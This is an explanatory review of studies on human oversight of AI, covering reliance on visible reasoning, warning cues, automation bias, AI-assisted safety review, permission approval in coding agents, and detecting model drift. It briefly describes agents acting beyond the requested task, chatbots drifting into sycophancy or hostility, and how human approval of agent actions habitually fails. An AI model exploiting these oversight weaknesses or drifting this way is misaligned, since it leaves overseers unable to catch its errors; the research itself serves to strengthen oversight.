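These volunteers knew they were looking for errors in problems that had clear answers. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used harder material, a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Each of 800 people read one piece of reasoning, which was either sound or had one planted flaw. They said whether it contained an error, and rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

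| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.2 |
| Left out a necessary step | 39% | 2.9 |
| Contradicted itself | 69% | 2.3 |
| Invented a detail | 66% | 2.2 |

People were better at detecting contradictions (sensitivity, or d′, of about 1.5) and invented details (1.4) than missing steps (0.75). Missing steps are hard to notice because nothing on the screen is wrong, and Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common flaw in the reasoning of six real models. People who agreed with the verdict trusted the system more (a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues conclude that trust mostly reflects agreement, which goes a little far, because trust did fall by about a point when the reasoning contradicted itself or invented something. Wording such as "clearly" and "without doubt" made people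 less likely to report an error, but didn't change their agreement or trust.

Visible reasoning can also persuade people to set aside things they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decided whether to hire job candidates and earned money for being right. The participants and the AI system saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the last 20 of 40 rounds, participants also saw a personality rating, which counted most towards the right decision. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. Participants made their own decision before they saw the AI's.

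When people had this extra information, they agreed with the AI 77% of the time if they saw only its recommendation, and 81% to 82% if they also saw its reasoning. The extra information raised their accuracy by 18 points when they saw no reasoning, 16 points when they saw a short version and 15 points when they saw a long one. In the earlier rounds, when the AI knew as much as they did and was better at the task, seeing its reasoning also increased agreement, which helped them slightly. So the reasoning made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not they should have. The effect was small, and the participants got no feedback to learn from.

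Signs of doubt in the reasoning, such as repeated self-checks, had mixed effects in *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of interactive displays of reasoning. Some participants doubted more when they saw hesitations, but most of the others trusted the answer more because they felt they understood it. People judged the answers correctly 16 or 17 times out of 18 with both the displays and the raw text, so the problems were too easy to show any benefit.

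### Warnings, delays and answering first

Friction means making advice a little harder to use, so that people think before they accept it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three kinds. The study gave 400 people two difficult questions from the US law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Everyone answered first, saw advice that was deliberately good or bad, and answered again. One group saw plain advice from GPT-4o. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw coloured highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The last saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out.

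These are the results for the law school questions, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Plain advice | Reminder to verify | Uncertain words highlighted | Answer left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |

People accepted less wrong advice with all three kinds of friction. With highlighting and unstated answers, they also accepted less right advice, though these drops could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of the two acceptance rates, and it did so on the law school questions but not on the jars. That result was one of 36 comparisons, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests, so one or two would probably have looked significant by chance.

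Highlighting made people less confident and led them to rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. People took much longer when the answer was left unstated. Bo and colleagues suggest that people weigh the effort of using a cue against its benefit, and that when the effort seems too great, they either ignore the advice or accept it as it stands. This would explain why a one-sentence reminder did at least as well as the more elaborate designs. But each participant saw the reminder only four times, and the researchers expect people to stop noticing it with longer use.

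A more basic limit of friction is that it gives people a reason to be careful without showing them which answer is wrong. Someone who couldn't solve a law school question the first time may do no better after a reminder. Asking people to answer first at least makes them form a view of their own. We can't tell from Bo's experiment how much this helps, because everyone in it answered first. Chen's participants also answered first, but the AI's reasoning still swayed them. Bo and colleagues didn't test a delay, such as the ten-second pause that reduced overreliance in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment.

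### How to tell whether a cue works

A good cue makes people treat right and wrong answers differently. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its users accept 72 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. The designers try two cues, a warning on every answer and a confidence label that is usually low when the answer is wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
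|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 72 of 80 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0.8 |
| Warning on every answer | 56 of 80 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0.8 |
| Informative label | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1.5 |

Both cues reduce overreliance from 70% to 40%, so they would look equally effective in a study that measured only overreliance. But the warning doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. It only makes them more reluctant to accept any answer, so they reject six more wrong answers but also 16 more right ones. If users corrected every wrong answer they rejected but went wrong whenever they rejected a right one, they would end up with 78 right answers without a cue, 68 with the warning and 84 with the label, compared with 80 if they accepted everything.

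Bo's unstated answers had almost exactly this effect on the jar estimates. If any move towards the advice counts as acceptance, people accepted 91% of good advice and 85% of bad advice when it was plain. When they had to work out the final number, they accepted 67% of good advice and 57% of bad advice. Their sensitivity was about 0.3 in both cases. On the law school questions, it was about 0.3 with plain advice, 0.4 with highlighting, 0.5 with unstated answers and 0.7 with the reminder. There were so few questions that only large differences would be reliable. In Kim's experiment, sensitivity was about −0.3 with the answer alone, which means people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. It rose to −0.2 with explanations and to 0.15 with sources.

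A ratio like the one Bo and colleagues used can also rise when people become more reluctant to accept answers. In the example, users accept right answers 1.3 times as often as wrong ones without a cue and 1.75 times as often with the warning, although their judgement is the same. Even the gap between the two acceptance rates grows, from 20 percentage points to 30.

A warning that fails this test may still be worth having if wrong answers do enough harm. In the example, the warning is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does nearly three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for a question about a drug dose, but probably not for a film quiz.

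## What happens when a person's job is to supervise the system?

Unlike someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose, an operator who supervises a system doesn't need most of its output. The system usually works well, and the operator's job is to notice the rare occasions when it doesn't and step in. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, so more people are likely to have this kind of job. Pilots and plant operators have had it for decades, and many have found it harder than doing the work themselves.

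### What automation leaves for the operator

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, and then leave operators the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

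People take over badly because they are out of practice. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Experienced operators lose this skill after years of only watching, and they have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely and running it takes more skill than usual. Operators who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it is doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

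Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, which suggest that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert operators to a fault, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail in an obvious way.

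Even a perfectly attentive operator would have trouble judging whether the system is right. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since the operator can't follow the decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short spell of manual control in each shift, or regular practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice at dealing with failures.

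Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it leaves open how far each problem extends to newer systems. The half-hour limit, for instance, applies to displays on which almost nothing happens. A developer watching an AI agent write code has plenty to look at, and so may struggle less with boredom than with following it all.

### Missing what the aid misses

Bainbridge expected alarms to make up for fading attention. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, spent four years with Kathleen Mosier and other colleagues studying how such aids affect their users. In *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, Skitka divides the errors of automation bias into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't announce it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it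 against other information, or despite contradictory information.

In one experiment, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into a red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

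| Average per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | not applicable |
| Correct responses, of 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved performance overall because it was right so often. But it also led to errors that people working without it almost never made, and 23% of those who had it followed all six of its wrong instructions.

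Excessive trust in the aid doesn't explain this well. People estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and the gauges that would have exposed its mistakes were on the same screen. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. The joystick needed constant attention, so it was reasonable to leave some of the watching to the aid, but less reasonable to follow an instruction that a glance at a gauge would have contradicted.

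Skitka then tried three remedies with another 144 students. Some worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some had training that either required them to verify instructions or explained the two kinds of error. A second person made no difference, perhaps because the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, and neither did the word "Verify". Training about the two errors reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Training that only required people to verify had no reliable effect. The participants were students, but according to the report, automation bias also persisted in a companion study with two-person crews of pilots.

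### Checking AI with help from AI

Many people who supervise AI systems judge their output, for example by deciding whether an agent's plan is safe or whether a model is lying. As the output gets longer and more complex, developers would like to give these people an AI assistant. They hope that people and models make different mistakes, so that together they catch more problems than either would alone.

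*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,957 questions from eight test sets, covering unsafe plans, deception, bias, factual claims and reasoning, among other things. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers. Three people answered each question with each kind of help, and three answered it with none. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

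Shi and colleagues define two measures by comparing this answer with the one a model gave by itself. Opportunity is the share of questions that people got right and the model got wrong. Risk is the share that the model got right and people got wrong. If H is 1 when people are right, and A is 1 when the AI model is right, then:

opportunity = Pr(H = 1 and A = 0)

risk = Pr(H = 0 and A = 1)

Without help, people got 62.5% of the questions right, and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. Out of every 100 questions, both were right on about 50 and both were wrong on 22. Only the people were right on 12.7 (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right on 15.5 (the risk). A perfect referee, who always chose the right answer when either side had it, would score 78.0%. A referee can add at most the smaller of the opportunity and the risk to the better side's score, here 12.7 points. If either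 were zero, one side would already have every right answer the other had, and combining them would add nothing.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet supplied up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason, and the person chose one. In the second, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered the ones it was confident about. The person could edit those answers and answered the rest. The table compares each kind of help with people working alone. The opportunity and risk figures for people with help are approximate and derived from the published accuracy rates.

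| | Right on all questions | Right where the model was wrong | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 13% | 16% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 7% | 11% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 13% | 14% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 8% | 7% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because two large shifts nearly cancelled out. With help, people were right more often where the model was right, by 7 points with Sonnet's answers and 12 with Gemini's smaller questions, but much less often where the model was wrong. A bank that wants good decisions on average might accept this result, but it is bad for a supervisor, whose main purpose is to catch the model's errors. For example, people recognised the danger in descriptions of unsafe agent plans 89.7% of the time on their own, but only 81.2% and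 84.9% of the time with the two kinds of help.

Showing people several answers was meant to help them spot a wrong one. But on the deception questions, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. The wrong answers may have been more persuasive. On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

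Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the changes. They collected the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show whether workers were assigned to conditions at random. The "model" in the table is the model answering alone, and its answers could differ from the advice people saw. On two of the test sets, it could search the web but the assistants could not, and on one of these, people did 26 points worse with Sonnet's suggested answers. On the questions about bias, by contrast, accuracy was more than 30 points higher with either kind of help.

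The researchers also chose test sets that left room for improvement. They looked for sets on which a model scored below 70%, and dropped some on which it was right about 96% of the time. Tasks like those would leave much less room for improvement.

Combining the person's and the model's answers afterwards worked no better. Shi and colleagues tried automatic rules that chose between the two, mostly based on how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of test set, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below whichever of the two did better alone. Earlier work on fact-checking offers a more promising approach, which is to show people the evidence a model has found but not its verdict.

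### Not knowing which mode the system is in

An operator can pay close attention and still misread a system if they are mistaken about its current mode. A mode is a setting that changes what the same action or display means. Mode confusion happens when a person acts as though the system were in a different mode, and automation surprise happens when the system does something its operator didn't expect. In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied both in airline pilots. They attributed them to the growing number of modes in modern cockpits, to modes that changed without a direct command from the pilot, and to displays that made the changes easy to miss.

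On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg in the dark. The pilots could set the descent as an angle or as a speed. They used the same knob for both and switched between them with a separate button. In angle mode, "-3.3" meant a descent of 3.3 degrees, which at the aircraft's speed would have been roughly 800 feet a minute. In speed mode, "-33" meant 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

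The investigators couldn't be certain what had happened in the cockpit. One of the explanations they considered most likely was that the crew had entered a descent angle while the system was in descent-speed mode. The display distinguished the two only by a decimal point and a small label, and the number looked right. Airbus later changed the display to show descent speed with four digits.

Bainbridge argued that operators must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they run into the same problems as a human team with no clear division of responsibility.

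Coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, have modes too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes modes in which the company's agent, Claude Code, asks permission before each action, sends each action through an automated check, or runs everything without asking. Users can also tell it not to ask again about a whole class of commands. A developer who forgets doing so may assume that the agent is doing nothing risky because it hasn't asked for permission.

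### Alarms that are usually false

The Air Inter aircraft had no system to warn the crew that it was too close to the ground, reportedly because such systems gave too many false warnings at the speeds the airline flew. False alarms can make people ignore warnings or respond to them more slowly, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. A nurse, for example, may learn to ignore an alarm that is mostly false. Missed events have the opposite effect, because people who know that an alarm sometimes fails to sound will keep checking for themselves.

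False alarms don't always lead people to ignore genuine warnings. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 warnings of possible collisions that US air traffic controllers had received, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they were ignoring the genuine ones. They had often redirected the aircraft before the warning came. They could see the traffic for themselves, so they didn't depend on the alarm to know which warnings mattered. The cry-wolf effect is probably strongest where people have little other information.

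Someone who approves an agent's actions one at a time is in a similar position to an operator with an over-sensitive alarm, because nearly every command the agent stops to show them is harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of how software developers make these decisions, notes earlier findings that people can pay less attention to security warnings when they see them repeatedly, an effect called habituation. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests.

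A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so the 97% approval rate proves little. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks without knowing the study's purpose. At some point, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

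The company published these figures to support replacing human approval with its own automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects and therefore had less to lose than developers whose files are at risk. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although testers who reached their fiftieth request may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

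Supervisors can fail because they are bored, but also because many requests give them little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of how agents handle files, analysed 290 reports of problems, and human review had played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains, and a developer would have to open the file to find out what that is.

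### Approving less and interrupting more

Approval catches so little that it isn't surprising people give it up. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

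One interpretation is that people become complacent. After the agent succeeds repeatedly, they stop checking and miss a rare failure, much as Bainbridge would have predicted. Anthropic prefers another interpretation, that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it matters. On this view, approving every step was never good supervision. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they do seem to pay attention when there is something substantial to judge.

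The rise in interruptions is only weak support for Anthropic's reading. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, and rarely needs to interrupt. Once they let it run, interrupting is the only way to stop it, so they would interrupt more often even if they watched no more closely. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings push newcomers towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions are also not typical of those who start. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical information or corrections, while 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

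An independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents gives more reason to worry about complacency. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The survey covered seven types, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was still 61%.

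People who gave agents more freedom also approved more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more without close review.

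The survey relies on developers' own reports, and "at least one of seven types" is an easy criterion to meet. For any single type, between 21% and 36% said they often approved it without close review. The same developers also described the kind of supervision Anthropic has in mind, with 57% saying they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). Fewer did so because it was about to run a risky command (34%). *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes an example of an agent going in the wrong direction. A user asked for a change to a text file, the agent began running installation commands instead, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

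Both readings can be right about different errors. Someone watching the general direction of the work can catch a misunderstanding, because it unfolds over several steps and the developer can usually undo the result. But a command can delete a database before anyone has time to interrupt. It therefore makes sense to stop approving routine, reversible steps while still checking those that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its customers' systems looked irreversible. That is few enough for a person to check, if they can be reliably identified.

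Supervisors also have to keep paying attention for as long as the system runs. Half of all turns in Claude Code take less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand took over 45 minutes. Few people will watch all of a run that long. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, who did much of their supervision before or after the agent worked. They set limits in advance, planned the task with the agent, watched some of the work as it happened and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

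Relying on tests works only if the tests would reveal the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 attempts at programming tasks in which the agent's work contained a hidden defect. In one task, the program handled refunds incorrectly, and rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to check its own code might not have revealed it. Participants supervised better in the second round than in the first. They chose checks that were more likely to expose the defect and were better at interpreting what they saw, though they didn't check more often.

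## Do people notice when a system's behaviour changes, and can the interface help?

People get better at supervising an AI system as they learn where it goes wrong, but that knowledge stays useful only while the system stays the same. Developers replace and adjust the models behind their products, sometimes through silent updates, which change a system's behaviour without public disclosure. A chatbot's manner may also shift as a conversation grows longer, without any update. Both are kinds of behavioural drift, a change over time in how a system responds to the same kind of input. Researchers can measure drift with automated tests, but most users have only their own impressions.

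Even a careful user would miss many changes. Suppose she knows an assistant has been right 90% of the time, and an update lowers this to 80%. If she checks every answer and counts the mistakes, she needs nearly 80 new answers to have a four-in-five chance of catching the drop while keeping the risk of a false alarm below one in twenty. She would need only about eight to catch a drop to 50%. Most users check only some answers and keep no count, so they will usually do worse.

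### Two models behind one screen

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people notice when one model replaces another. They recruited 252 people online for a task based on photographs from the American Civil War. In each of eight rounds, participants saw a portrait and a ranked list of similar faces, and looked for other pictures of the same person. The list came from one of two Microsoft face-recognition models, one from 2017 and one from 2021. The experimenters picked the model at random each round and never named it. After each round except the first, participants said whether the model seemed the same as in the previous round.

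On the 20 portraits in the study, the newer model returned about 20 results on average and the older one 378. The newer model also found 76% of the correct matches, against 54% for the older one, and ranked them higher. Yet participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in only 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons.

| | Said it had changed | Said it was the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model had changed | 56.98% | 43.02% |
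| The model had not changed | 61.62% | 38.38% |

Signal detection theory suits this task, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring of AI systems in general as a signal detection problem. Here the signal is a change of model, so the hit rate is 0.570 and the false-alarm rate is 0.616:

d′ = z(0.570) − z(0.616) = 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12

c = −(0.18 + 0.30) / 2 = −0.24

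A sensitivity of −0.12 is close enough to zero to mean that participants could not tell whether the model had changed. The negative response bias means they leaned towards saying "it changed". Mohanty and colleagues describe them as significantly better at identifying changes than at recognising sameness, but this leaning alone would produce that difference. The published percentages imply that the model had changed in about 56% of comparisons, so someone who answered "changed" every time would have scored higher than the participants.

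### What people went by

When participants compared two rounds, the screen showed some of the information they needed, including how many results each round had returned and how long it had taken. For two of the four groups, the experimenters had also slowed one of the models down, so the waiting time revealed which model was running. Neither the number of results nor the waiting time significantly predicted what participants said.

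The number of results was a less obvious clue than one would expect from the averages. The old model returned more than 600 results for nine of the portraits but 38 or fewer for seven others, which is well within the newer model's range. A jump from 25 results to 790 could therefore happen without any change of model. Still, judging by the published counts, a person who assumed that every list of more than 60 faces came from the old model would have been right in roughly two-thirds of comparisons. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, monitoring requires that a cue is available, that the person detects it, and that they know what it means. Nobody had told these participants what a long list meant, and they never learned whether their guesses were right.

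Their answers did depend on how accurate they thought the model had been. After each round, they rated its accuracy from −100 to 100, and the gap between two ratings strongly predicted whether they called the models different. The paper contradicts itself on the direction of this effect. The methods section interprets the coefficient of −0.896 to mean that a bigger gap made people less likely to detect a switch, while the findings section says that a bigger gap made them much more likely to call the models different. The paper doesn't state whether its statistical model was predicting "different" or "same". If it was predicting "same", the negative sign fits the findings section, which is also more plausible because someone who gets much worse results than before has a reason to suspect a different model.

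This was a poor clue because the ratings depended heavily on the portrait. Each match participants thought they had found raised their rating by about 24 points, while the newer model raised it by about 14. Since nearly every round had a new portrait, a run of bad luck could be mistaken for a new model. One participant noticed the same matches in two rounds and wrongly concluded that the model had not changed. Another decided that a new model was paying attention to ethnic features, although the model had not changed.

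Participants rated the newer model higher on average (33.6 versus 18.3), without knowing which was which. But individual ratings varied so much that, going by the published statistics, a random round with the newer model would be rated higher than a random round with the old one only about 58% of the time. The difference is clear across all 2,016 rounds, but someone who had seen only eight could hardly notice it.

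People also behaved differently with the newer model, although they hadn't noticed the switch. They spent about 17 seconds less on each round and scrolled past about 12 fewer results, largely because there were fewer to look at. They found 63% of the correct matches instead of 56%. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to their behaviour, except that they scrolled through about two more results.

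The experiment probably underestimates how well regular users notice changes. Participants had only eight rounds to form expectations, and the model could switch back and forth at random, while a real update typically happens once and lasts. Someone who has used a tool every day for a year has a much better basis for comparison.

### Having both versions to compare

Mohanty and colleagues also studied regular users, who knew about the change. Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying old portraits, had added the newer model beside the old one, with a button to switch between them. Ten active users investigated ten photographs each over two weeks and kept diaries. They preferred the newer model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19.

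The users easily saw that the newer model returned fewer results, but disagreed about almost everything else. Different users thought that it focused on the eyes, ears and mouth, on facial hair, on the eyes and nose, or on hairstyle. Two believed that the old model focused particularly on hats. One suspected that the newer model was reading words written on the photographs. Some thought the old model was slower, though both took the same time, and one explained that this was because it had to produce more results.

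These folk theories are a sign of update opacity, which means that users cannot say why a new version answers differently from the old one. The users knew that the model had changed and could compare the two versions as often as they liked, but this didn't show them what had changed. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) also distinguishes knowing that something has changed from understanding the change. Users were asked for comparisons in their diaries, which may have prompted some theories they would not otherwise have formed.

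### When the explanations change

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found that people could perceive a change under much more favourable conditions. Participants made 30 predictions with help from an AI model, which was updated after the first 15. In one experiment they judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most people know little about. In two others they judged whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. With each prediction, the model highlighted the two features that had influenced it most, such as the texture of a mushroom's cap and the spacing of its gills. Before the update, the same three pairs of features kept recurring so that people could learn how the model worked.

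The experimenters then announced that the model was updating and had everyone wait while it supposedly did so. Afterwards, all participants in a given experiment saw the same predictions, but the explanations varied by group. One group saw the same features as before, a second saw about half replaced, and a third saw nearly all replaced. At the end, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the updated model used very different features.

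The table shows how much higher the third group's ratings were than the first group's, in standard deviations. The right-hand column covers only people who had correctly answered three questions about the model's original patterns.

| | Everyone | People who had learned the old patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Loans, explanations became more sensible | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Loans, explanations became less sensible | no reliable difference | 0.48 |

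"More sensible" here means that the model switched from citing things like the month an applicant opened their first credit account to citing income and credit score. Both mushroom figures could just about be due to chance. In the loan experiments, people who had learned the old patterns clearly noticed that the patterns were gone, but only 27% to 29% of participants in each experiment had learned all three.

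These gaps are roughly comparable to a d′, and all of them are larger than the −0.12 from the face-recognition study. But the two experiments set very different tasks. Wang and Yin told participants that an update had happened and when, so they only had to judge its size. After 15 practice trials with a few repeated patterns, the explanation showed the change on every trial. Participants in the face-recognition study had to infer a change from lists of faces that would have differed from round to round anyway. Wang and Yin also deliberately made the changes unusually stark, and suggest that their effects are upper bounds.

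Noticing the change didn't affect how often people adopted the model's predictions, but on the loan task it did affect how they felt about the model. Their trust and satisfaction rose when the explanations became more sensible and fell when they became less so. In all three experiments, people who perceived a bigger change also tended to believe that the updated model had become more accurate. They had little basis for this, since nobody told them which predictions were right. Wang and Yin suspect that people assume updates are improvements because they are used to hearing about new products.

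### Measuring drift inside a conversation

A chatbot's model stays the same during a conversation, but its input grows because the model processes the whole conversation each time it replies. A chatbot that begins as a neutral assistant can therefore become more flattering, romantic or hostile. This may happen in small steps, with each reply sounding much like the one before. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tried to show users this drift by measuring it inside the model.

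As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Earlier research had found that some traits correspond to directions in these numbers, so the activations shift one way when the model is empathetic and the opposite way when it is cold. To find the direction for empathy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small openly available model, the researchers had it answer the same 40 questions with instructions to be empathetic in some runs and unempathetic in others. They averaged the activations for each kind of reply, then subtracted the unempathetic average from the empathetic one to get v, a list of numbers that points towards empathy. They did the same for toxicity, romantic tone, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), sophistication and how robotic the model sounded.

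They could then score the model at any point in a conversation:

s = (a · v) / |v|²

Here a stands for the activations at the end of the user's latest message, just before the model replies. The product a · v comes from multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and it is large when a points the same way as v. Dividing it by the squared length of v gives the number of lengths of v that the activations extend in that direction. If v were (3, 4) and a were (6, 3), a · v would be 30 and |v|² would be 25, so the score would be 1.2. If a were (4, −3), the score would be 0 because the activations would have no component in the empathetic direction. A negative score means the activations point towards the opposite trait. Finally, the researchers rescaled the scores using the extremes from simulated conversations so that people could compare traits.

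To check the scores, the researchers had another AI model write instructions calling for each trait at ten levels of strength. The scores rose almost in a straight line with the intended level, which accounted for at least 90% of their variation for every trait. Three people also rated a sample of the instructions, and their ratings were within about one point of the intended level on average.

### A display that updates with every message

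The interface put these scores beside an ordinary chat window. A circular chart showed the current level of every trait, and a panel below it showed how one trait changed during the conversation. Under each message, the interface named the trait that had changed most since the previous message, and the matching parts of the display pulsed.

Karny and colleagues tested the interface with 246 people, who each had two ten-minute conversations, one with a plain assistant and one with a chatbot whose instructions described it as bold, independent and willing to play any character. Nobody had a display in the first conversation. In the second, a third of participants again had none, a third had a static chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, and a third had the full dynamic display. Participants rated the six traits before and after each conversation. Each person's error was the typical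 distance between their ratings and the model's scores, averaged over the conversation.

In the first conversation, people were typically off by 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, about a third of its length. Ten minutes of chatting made their ratings less accurate than the ones they had given after reading the chatbot's instructions. In the second conversation, people with either display had smaller errors than people with none (d = −0.36), and errors were smaller with the dynamic display than with the static one (d = −0.32). These effects are modest. A randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. The displays helped mostly in conversations with the role-playing chatbot, which was harder to predict.

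The dynamic display did not do significantly better than the static one when the researchers compared people's ratings with the scores at the end of the conversation, the comparison that should depend most on following the drift. They had expected this result because they had asked participants to rate the conversation as a whole.

### Graded against the display

Participants' errors were measured against the same scores that the display showed them. By copying the chart, people who could see it would have made smaller errors than people who couldn't, even if the scores had nothing to do with how the chatbot behaved. The smaller errors therefore show that people read the display and gave it some weight, but not that they understood the chatbot better.

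Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not simply read the answer off the display, because they had to judge the whole conversation and no single moment of the display showed its average. This is partly convincing, but people can average a line on a chart by eye, and the dynamic display may have done better than the static one because it showed more of the readings that made up the average. The reply doesn't apply to the ratings people gave before the second conversation, when the chart was next to the form. The displays had their largest effect on those ratings (d = −0.49), and the researchers describe that task mainly as a check that people could read the chart.

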